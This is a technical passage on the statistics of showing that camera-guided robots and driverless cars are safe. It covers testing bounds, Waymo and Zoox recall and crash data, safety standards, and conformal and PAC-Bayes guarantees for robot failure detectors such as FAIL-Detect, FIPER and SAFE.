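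The same argument applies to a motor that has weakened since the last run, a load whose weight isn't visible, and a delay that leaves every image looking normal. If the encoder discards a hazard, however, a score computed from the pixels might still detect it, although no score computed from the latent state can.

Hidden changes in dynamics become visible once the robot moves, because its predictions stop matching what it sees. Yang's detector uses this. It relies on a *cumulative sum* test, which in its standard form updates

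*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *b* − *k*),

where *e*ₜ is the latest prediction error, *b* its recent average and *k* a small allowance for noise. The alarm sounds when *S*ₜ passes a threshold. Suppose the usual error is 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If the error jumps to 3 and *b* has not yet caught up, the sum grows by 1.5 per step and the alarm sounds at the fourth step. At 15 steps a second, that takes about 0.27 seconds, in which a car moving at 2 metres per second travels about half a metre.

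Checking the world model's predictions against later camera images can reveal an error only after at least one bad prediction, so it can't prevent a failure that a single action causes, such as dropping a glass. The check also relies on the camera to show what really happened. In front of a glass door, the world model may predict an open doorway, and the next image may appear to show one. The prediction and the image then agree until the robot hits the door, unless the robot has another kind of sensor, such as sonar.

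## How much testing would be enough

A robot can pass every test and still fail in use because some failures are too rare to appear in testing. The number of trials determines how rare a failure the test can rule out. The calculation is the same for any failure a designer can count, such as crashes, dropped objects or hazards that an uncertainty estimator missed.

### The bound from failure-free trials

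Suppose a robot fails in each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

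After 100 episodes without a failure, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails in less than 3% of episodes. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the limit is 0.03%. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with that many episodes would produce a failure at least 95% of the time.

A test with no failures can make a robot look more reliable than it is. A robot that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without a failure. If a test of *n* independent episodes has no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two.

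The same formula works for failures per hour. To show a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours, a team needs 3,000 failure-free hours, which ten robots can complete in under two weeks. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for a single robot. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If all of them drove day and night, they would need 76 years to reach 3 billion hours.

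### Targets that testing can't reach

Systems such as flight controls have very low failure targets because one failure can kill many people. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, cite typical limits on the probability of failure of between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000.

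Butler and Finelli examined whether the reliability of a program's final version can be predicted from how much it improves as developers fix bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, and made the optimistic assumption that this trend would continue. At ten inputs a second, meeting the target requires a failure chance of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the program would reach after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

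Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. Suppose three teams write the program separately, and the machine acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But checking that the failures are independent takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's reliability directly.

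In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. A designer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson tested independence directly by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

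Multiplying the failure rates of a camera-guided robot's predictor and its uncertainty estimator can understate the risk if the same conditions cause both to fail. For example, the predictor might make a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the estimator might have missed one hazard in 1,000 during tests. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected error in a million hours. But if glare causes most of the errors and also keeps the uncertainty estimate low, the estimator might miss half of all errors, which makes the true rate one in 2,000 hours.

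Faster testing helps in a few cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A camera-guided robot handles many inputs a second, so it gains much less. A simulator can run faster than real time, but its failure-free hours support claims only about the simulated world.

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up on showing by experiment that software meets it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Life-critical software may well meet its target, but testing alone can't demonstrate that it does.

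### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organization RAND, makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

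A fleet that drives this far may well have some deaths, and we then need to know how precisely we can estimate the death rate. A count of *x* events has a standard deviation of about √*x*, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√*x*. This margin falls to 20% of *x* when *x* = (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes.

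| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

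Smaller improvements take more driving to prove, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a fixed, exactly known death rate for human drivers, when that rate actually fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence before it drives, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. The post concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

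By Bayes' rule, a developer's confidence in a car after testing depends heavily on their confidence beforehand. Suppose a car's true rate is either 0.5 or 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. A developer who initially gave the higher rate a 10% probability would now give it 4%, while one who started at 50% would still give it 27%.

### Why real tests prove less than the formula

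The formula assumes independent trials, but consecutive steps of a run are correlated. For example, a robot that has safely driven halfway down a corridor will probably manage the rest. If a robot completes 100 runs of 300 steps, dividing 3 by the 30,000 steps gives a limit of 0.01% per step, but it is safer to divide by the 100 runs, which gives a limit of 3% per run.

Even the runs may not be independent. If all 100 took place in five buildings, the designer has only five trials for estimating how often the robot would have trouble in a new building. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a limit of 45%.

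Designers also use test data to choose thresholds and other settings, and the setting that did best may have done so by chance. If 20 settings all fail in 3% of runs, each has about a 5% chance of no failures in 100 runs. If their results were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one had no failures. The designer would then pick that one and report no failures. One correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of settings, which for 20 settings doubles the upper limit on the failure rate to about 6/*n*. Testing the chosen setting on new data avoids the problem.

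The results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled its 105 vehicles in July 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the recall covered software in use since April 23, and Zoox released an update on July 15. If every vehicle had driven day and night for those 83 days, the fleet would have logged about 209,000 hours. The limit for any kind of failure that never occurred in that time would be one in 70,000 hours. After the update, Zoox has to start counting hours again unless it can show that the update didn't make that failure more likely.

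A fix may also fail. Some Waymo vehicles stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing, which led to a recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said every affected vehicle had the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

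### The case for judging by results

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rate with human drivers'. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US association of state highway safety offices, argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by single incidents or viral videos. On this view, the whole vehicle's record matters more than a guarantee about one component.

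There is a good case for judging the car by its crash rate, because that reflects everything that happens after a warning, including braking, steering and help from a remote operator. Testing the uncertainty estimator alone doesn't show whether another sensor detects the same hazards, which may make a weak estimator harmless, or whether the car acts on the estimates, without which even an excellent estimator is useless.

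The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

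Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, they would have had about 203 crashes. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 64 is about 49 to 82, so neither luck nor a few misjudged descriptions could explain the difference.

Kalra and Paddock had expected that test driving might be able to settle only crash rates, and there is still little data on deaths. At the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 50 million miles would produce about half a death on average. By May 2026, Waymo's own data covered 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Even if nobody had died in those miles, they would show with only 84% confidence that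 Waymo's death rate was below the 2013 human rate.

The advantage also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that during the study period Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often drive empty, which reduces injuries without making the driving safer. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

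### Smoke, floods and glare

An average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If one mile in a million were driven through heavy smoke, Waymo's 50 million miles would include 50 such miles. One crash every ten of those miles would be a terrible record, but it would add only five crashes to the 64 and reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to 66%.

Regulatory documents from 2026 describe several failures in such conditions. The companies write the recall reports themselves and file them with NHTSA. The Tesla case is the Full Self-Driving investigation described earlier, which is still open.

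| Condition | Detection | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | The software may not detect it | Entered a fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away |
| Flooded road (Waymo) | The car detected the water | Slowed down and drove on |
| Freeway construction zone (Waymo) | The car may not recognize it | May enter and drive at speed |
| Glare, dust and other poor visibility (Tesla) | Missed, or no alert until just before the crash | Crashed |

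The flood case best shows why a better uncertainty estimate may not make a robot safe, because the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars may drive if flooding is likely, which keeps them away from flooded roads but does not change how they respond to them.

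Zoox found only one smoke-related event in its records, and nobody was hurt. The Tesla investigation covers nine crashes. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have led to under-reporting.

Calculating a rate from nine crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove, so NHTSA asked Tesla in its July letter for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The agency also asked which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognize, and how long it takes to detect the others and alert the driver.

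The freeway case shows how quickly a good record can stop applying. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a July recall of Waymo cars that might enter construction zones at speed, partly because they prioritized avoiding other hazards. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after more cars entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The IIHS comparison could not have predicted this because it included no driverless freeway miles.

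Many of these incidents never enter the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, and a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything. In July, the top US road-safety official spoke of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

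The recalls don't refute the crash statistics. People also drive into floods, and no one has compared their rate with that of Waymo's cars. The IIHS result is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on the city streets where the cars operated, but weak evidence that a car will detect smoke or respond to it correctly. A robot maker without a large fleet can't use this kind of evidence before release.

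### What safety standards require

Standards for such systems mostly require a reasoned argument supported by evidence, and let the developer set the numerical targets. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare blinding a camera. Developers have to identify the conditions that can trigger these hazards, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. They also have to choose and justify their own criterion for acceptable risk. The standard includes example calculations of how much testing a criterion implies, but sets no universal limit.

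ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to machine learning in road vehicles. It calls for evidence about the training data, the tests and the monitoring of the system in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, each supported by arguments and evidence. Developers must also track indicators during operation that would show if a claim no longer holds. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail threshold for crashes or missed hazards.

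The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to regulating uncertainty estimates. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the range for which they have established the system's performance, monitor the confidence of the outputs, and inform users of deviations. It also asks for numerical bounds on how well a model generalizes to new data, but does not specify how tight they must be. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

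In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) explained that standards tend not to require a measured reliability figure because they cover all software, and engineers can measure the reliability of only some of it. Ashmore warned that a developer who merely follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

NHTSA is working on competency standards for driverless vehicles and aims to finish them before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that manufacturers should have to show how a vehicle behaves in each high-risk condition, including when its confidence drops.

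Staging rare conditions can reduce the amount of testing needed. A team that stages 300 encounters with smoke and sees no failure can claim a failure rate below 1% per encounter. If the robot meets smoke once in 100,000 hours of normal use, smoke will cause less than one failure in 10 million hours. Showing this through ordinary driving would take 30 million failure-free hours. Staging works only if the staged smoke resembles real smoke and the estimate of how often the robot meets smoke is right. It also does not cover conditions that nobody thought to stage.

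## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Testing measures how often a robot fails once its settings are fixed. In *conformal calibration*, the designer instead chooses how often a bound may fail, such as 5% of the time, and uses a set of recorded errors to calculate how wide the bound must be. The method works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

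### The rank argument

Suppose a robot car's network has predicted the time to collision in 99 recorded cases not used in its training, and the designer knows the true time in each. A case's score is the number of seconds by which the network overestimated the time. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

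The new score is among the 95 smallest of all 100 exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 known scores, so the bound is that 95th score. If it is 0.9 seconds, a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gives a lower bound of 2.1 seconds on the true time.

With *K* calibration scores and an allowed failure rate *δ*, the bound is the *p*th smallest score, where

*p* = ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

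and the brackets mean rounding up. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, prove that a new score stays within this bound with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. If ties never happen, the probability is also at most 1 − *δ* + 1/(*K* + 1), so the bound isn't needlessly wide. When *p* is larger than *K*, the bound is infinite. A 5% allowance therefore takes at least 19 scores.

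The argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that if somebody shuffled them, nobody could tell from the scores which case was new. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but independence isn't necessary. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card affects what the others can be. A new frame from one building is not exchangeable with 99 frames from a corridor in another. Training cases and new cases aren't exchangeable either, because the network was fitted to the training cases and makes smaller errors on them.

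The designer can choose the score. For example, each score can be an overestimate divided by the network's own standard deviation *s*. If *q* is the 95th smallest score, the car can stop when *m* − *qs* < 2, so *q* replaces the multiplier of 2 in the stopping rule from the first section. A poor estimator leads to a large *q* and many needless stops, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, and a designer usually has only one calibration set. The table shows how far below 95% the rate can fall with an unlucky calibration set, assuming the scores are independent and have no ties.

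| Calibration scores | Bound for a 5% allowance | One set in 20 gives coverage below |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Infinite | – |
| 19 | Largest score | 85% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 91% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 94% |

A designer needs 59 scores to be 95% sure that the largest one covers at least 95% of new cases. The calculation is the same as for failure-free trials.

### From single predictions to whole runs

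A robot makes a new prediction at every step, so the chance of at least one failure grows over a run. If each of 50 predictions had an independent 5% chance of violating its bound, 92% of runs would contain at least one violation.

One solution is to split the allowance, giving each of the 50 steps 0.1%. The chance of any violation is then at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, regardless of how the steps depend on one another. But a bound with a 0.1% allowance requires at least 999 scores. Steps from the same run aren't exchangeable, so each run supplies only one score for each step's bound, and the designer needs at least 999 calibration runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such bounds also become too wide to be practical as runs get longer.

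The designer can instead score each run by its largest error. Whole runs can be exchangeable even though the steps within them are not, so 19 runs are enough. The bound is the largest of the 19 scores, and a new run's error stays within it at every step with a probability of at least 95%.

This bound needs far less data, but it is the same at every step, so it has to be wide enough for the hardest moment of a run. Suppose a robot's position error is usually about 2 cm in a corridor and 20 cm in a doorway, and the largest error in the 19 runs is 50 cm. The robot then has to allow for a 50 cm error in the corridor too. With so few runs, one unusual run can also determine the bound.

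The designer can remove much of this waste by dividing each step's error by the typical error at that step before taking the largest value. If the largest ratio in the 19 runs is 2.5, the bound is 5 cm in the corridor and 50 cm in the doorway. This method requires some extra runs to measure the typical errors, and the doorway has to come at about the same step in every run.

Many failure detectors use a version of this called *functional conformal prediction*. The designer uses one group of successful runs to calculate the average score *μ*ₜ and a typical spread *s*ₜ at each step *t*. For each run in a second group, the designer finds the largest value of (score − *μ*ₜ)/*s*ₜ, then uses the conformal formula to turn these values into a width *h*. During use, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds *μ*ₜ + *hs*ₜ.

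### False alarms or misses

Suppose a designer takes the highest uncertainty score from each of 19 successful runs and sets the alarm threshold at the largest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. This limit doesn't measure how many failures the detector will catch, because the calculation used only successful runs. A detector that gave each run a random score would meet the same guarantee and catch about 5% of failures.

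The same applies to Cao and Bansal's simulated car, where the ensemble's score hardly changed before the collision in the slippery zone. A conformal threshold on that score could limit false alarms on normal drives to 5%, but the car would still crash without warning.

To limit missed failures, the designer needs recordings of failed runs. The designer finds the highest score before the failure in each of 19 failed runs and sets the threshold at the lowest of these. A new failure of the same kind goes undetected only if its highest score is the lowest of all 20, which has a probability of at most 5%. Because this threshold doesn't take successful runs into account, the detector may raise false alarms often. And if all 19 failures were dropped cups, the guarantee doesn't cover a collision with a glass door.

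| Runs that set the threshold | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs in familiar conditions | False alarms in those conditions | All misses, and false alarms in new conditions |
| Recorded failures | Misses of failures like those | Misses of other failures, and all false alarms |

A team with both successful and failed runs can calculate a limit on the threshold from each. If the successful runs give a minimum of 0.6 and the failed runs give a maximum of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 keeps both false alarms and missed failures rare. If the failed runs instead give a maximum of 0.4, no threshold keeps both rare, and the team needs a better score or has to accept more false alarms or more missed failures.

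The runs used to set a threshold determine which mistake a 5% guarantee limits. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector discussed below, sets its threshold on successful runs and states that crossing it allows one to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − *α*, where *α* is the allowance. With a 5% allowance, 95% is the share of successful runs that stay below the threshold, though the wording can be misread as a 95% chance that the failure is real. When failures are rare, most alarms can still be false, as the earlier calculation for rare hazards showed.

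### What an average can hide

Suppose a robot is in front of a glass door in 4% of cases, where its bound always fails, and the bound holds in 99% of the other cases. Overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 95%, as promised, even though the robot hits the glass doors. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

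It would be better to have 95% coverage for every possible input. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved earlier by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that rules this out unless one makes further assumptions. Let *C*(*x*) be the interval that a method gives for input *x*, and suppose that

P(*Y* is in *C*(*x*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − *α*

for every possible distribution of the data and almost every *x*. Then the expected length of *C*(*x*) is infinite at almost every *x* that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Camera images come close to this case, since a robot practically never receives the same image twice. The calibration data then contain no example of exactly this *x*, and without further assumptions the true values at *x* could be completely different from those at similar inputs. Only an unlimited interval is safe against that.

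A weaker aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. One crude method is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures, 0.5% of cases, fell into one group with a tenth of the cases, that group's failure rate would be 5%. The resulting intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for all such groups and all distributions can give much narrower intervals on average.

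Designers can name a few groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. Each group needs at least 19 cases for a 5% allowance. If glass doors make up 4% of cases, collecting 19 of them takes about 475 cases on average. The robot also has to identify which group a case belongs to, and if it could recognize glass doors reliably, it wouldn't need a special bound for them. Groups based on something the robot measures well, such as its speed, are more practical. Geng and colleagues calibrate separate error bounds for different regions of the robot's state because, for example, a camera image may blur at high speed.

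Within each group the coverage is still an average, so a bound for "high speed" may not hold at high speed in fog. Some later methods come closer to coverage at every input by adding assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes one such method, which assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for failure predictors

The other main approach is to bound the error rate of a trained failure predictor directly. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) does this with *PAC-Bayes* theory (PAC means "probably approximately correct").

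They start with a fixed control policy and *N* training environments, such as layouts of obstacles or objects to grasp. They assume that these environments, and the new ones the robot will meet, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The policy runs once in each training environment and either succeeds or fails. A second network, the failure predictor, uses recent camera images to decide at each step whether to raise an alarm. It makes an error if it raises an alarm in a successful run or fails to raise one before a failure. Each run counts as one data point, so the steps within it don't have to be independent.

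Training produces a probability distribution *Q* over predictors, and the bound applies to the average error of predictors drawn from it. Before seeing the data, the designer also fixes a starting distribution *P*. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of training environments,

error in new environments ≤ training error + √[(KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / (2*N*)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training has moved the predictors from the starting distribution. A large shift can reduce the training error by fitting noise in the data, so the formula penalizes it. For example, if the training error is 6%, the divergence is 5 and *δ* = 1%, the error in new environments is at most 14.3% with 1,000 training environments and at most 8.7% with 10,000.

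The 99% in this example is the probability of drawing training environments for which the bound holds. Conformal calibration instead averages over good and bad calibration sets, and Farid and colleagues see this difference as an advantage of their approach. However, their approach requires the environments to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

The bound above combines false alarms and misses, which can be misleading when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, a predictor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 1%. Farid and colleagues therefore derived separate bounds for the two mistakes and let the designer give misses more weight in training. This approach can limit misses, unlike a threshold set on successful runs, because its training data include failures. With 1,000 environments and a 1% failure rate, however, there would be only about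 ten failed runs to train on.

They tested the method in simulation and on hardware, with a drone that had to fly past obstacles, some hidden behind others, and a robot arm that had to grasp objects using a color-and-depth camera on its wrist. They report that the measured error rates were close to the bounds and that acting on the predictions made the robots safer. The guarantee covers new obstacle layouts from the same distribution as the training layouts, which is more than a test score offers, but it doesn't extend to a different kind of building.

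### FAIL-Detect

Recent work has focused on generative robot policies, which gradually turn random noise into a sequence of actions. These policies usually learn by imitating human demonstrations, so their training data contain few failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that needs only successful runs.

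logpZO was the most consistent of several scores compared by the researchers who proposed it. It uses a network trained to turn the policy's observations from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce an output too large to be typical noise, so the score is the output's squared length. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a functional conformal threshold set with a 5% allowance for false alarms.

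Xu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They also changed the conditions, for example by moving the simulated camera up 10 cm during a run or crumpling the real towel beforehand. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Using the best-performing score in each case, they got an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a designer would have to choose the score before seeing the results.

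Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether the detector's errors are mostly missed failures or false alarms. If it raised false alarms on exactly 5% of successes, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that it caught 57% of failures. But a detector that caught 95% of failures and raised false alarms on 43% of successes would have the same balanced accuracy.

On the real robot, the threshold set on familiar runs sometimes worked badly under changed conditions, and some scores flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that the robot was often slow or jerky in these runs even when it succeeded, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. The guarantee didn't cover these runs because the calibration runs came from the original conditions. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but requires collecting those runs first.

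The real-robot thresholds also rest on little data. Xu and colleagues set the width of the band using 12 to 23 successful runs, depending on the task and setting. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the largest score only limits the false-alarm rate to 1 in 13, or 7.7%, so the nominal 5% can't be guaranteed. They found that changing the allowed rate between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, but with so few runs, most of these rates lead to the same threshold.

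### FIPER

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined two scores in a detector called FIPER. The first measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A network with fixed random weights processes the policy's features, and a second network learns to copy its output on successful runs. The score is the difference between the two outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar images.

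The second score measures the policy's uncertainty about how to move. FIPER samples many possible movements for the same image, sorts the predicted positions of the robot's hand into small cells and calculates the entropy of their distribution. The entropy stays low if the movements follow two clear options, such as going left or right around an obstacle, because the positions fill only a few cells, and it rises as the positions spread over many cells.

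FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. Requiring both can't add false alarms, so if each threshold limits them to 5%, the combined rule does too. Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers recognizing successful runs but not detecting failures, since that would require failure data.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The results table compares three types of threshold and a variant that raises the alarm if either score is high, with all figures averaged over allowances from 1% to 10%.

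| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Whole-run band | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Whole-run constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Whole-run band | 98% | 82% |
| Either score is high | Whole-run constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score is high | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% |

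The paper's main result, a 91% detection rate, comes from a threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover. That threshold applies the full false-alarm allowance at every step, so the chance of a false alarm grows over the run. With the two whole-run thresholds, which the guarantee covers, FIPER detected 72% and 59% of failures.

Even these two had false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above the highest allowance of 10%. The theorem applies to successful runs under familiar conditions, and most of the tests changed the conditions, for example by using blocks of a different size, so these rates don't contradict it. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty score and set the thresholds on the same runs, although they acknowledge that the proof requires separate runs. They had ten calibration runs for each real task, enough under the conformal formula for an allowance of 10% but not 9%.

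Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the step-by-step threshold, FIPER raised false alarms on 7% of successful runs in the chair-pushing task and on 56% in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. The 7% comes from only 20 test runs, about a third of which failed. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and the type of threshold using results from these same five tasks, so results on a new task may well be worse.

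### SAFE and its successors

FAIL-Detect and FIPER each monitor a policy that performs one task. SAFE is meant for vision-language-action policies, which may receive untested instructions. It trains a small network on the policy's internal features, using both successful and failed runs from a set of training tasks. The threshold comes only from the successful runs on those tasks. Learning from failures may improve the score, but the guarantee still limits only false alarms.

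The tests covered four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, as well as a real robot arm. The arm performed 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Three of these tasks, chosen at random, served as the unseen tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the version that did best on unseen tasks.

| Test | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average | 0.81 | 0.78 |
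| Real robot arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

On unseen tasks, the detector performed only slightly worse in simulation, but on the real arm it lost most of its advantage over guessing. This may be because the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

The false-alarm guarantee didn't carry over reliably to unseen tasks either. The rate stayed close to the chosen allowance in two of the five tests and exceeded it in the other three. None of the detectors used for comparison kept to the allowance in all five. The theorem doesn't cover new tasks because their runs aren't exchangeable with runs of the old ones. *FailureSpot* (2026), a newer detector for the same kind of policy, also sets its threshold on successful runs from training tasks, so its guarantee has the same limits.

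*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and other changes. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real, averaged over allowances from 10% to 90%. With the policy π₀, SAFE scored 0.41, while an alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately altered runs to both the training and the calibration data raised SAFE's score to 0.54. With another policy, π₀-FAST, the same change raised SAFE's score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for an alarm that always sounds.

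## Keeping a guarantee when conditions change

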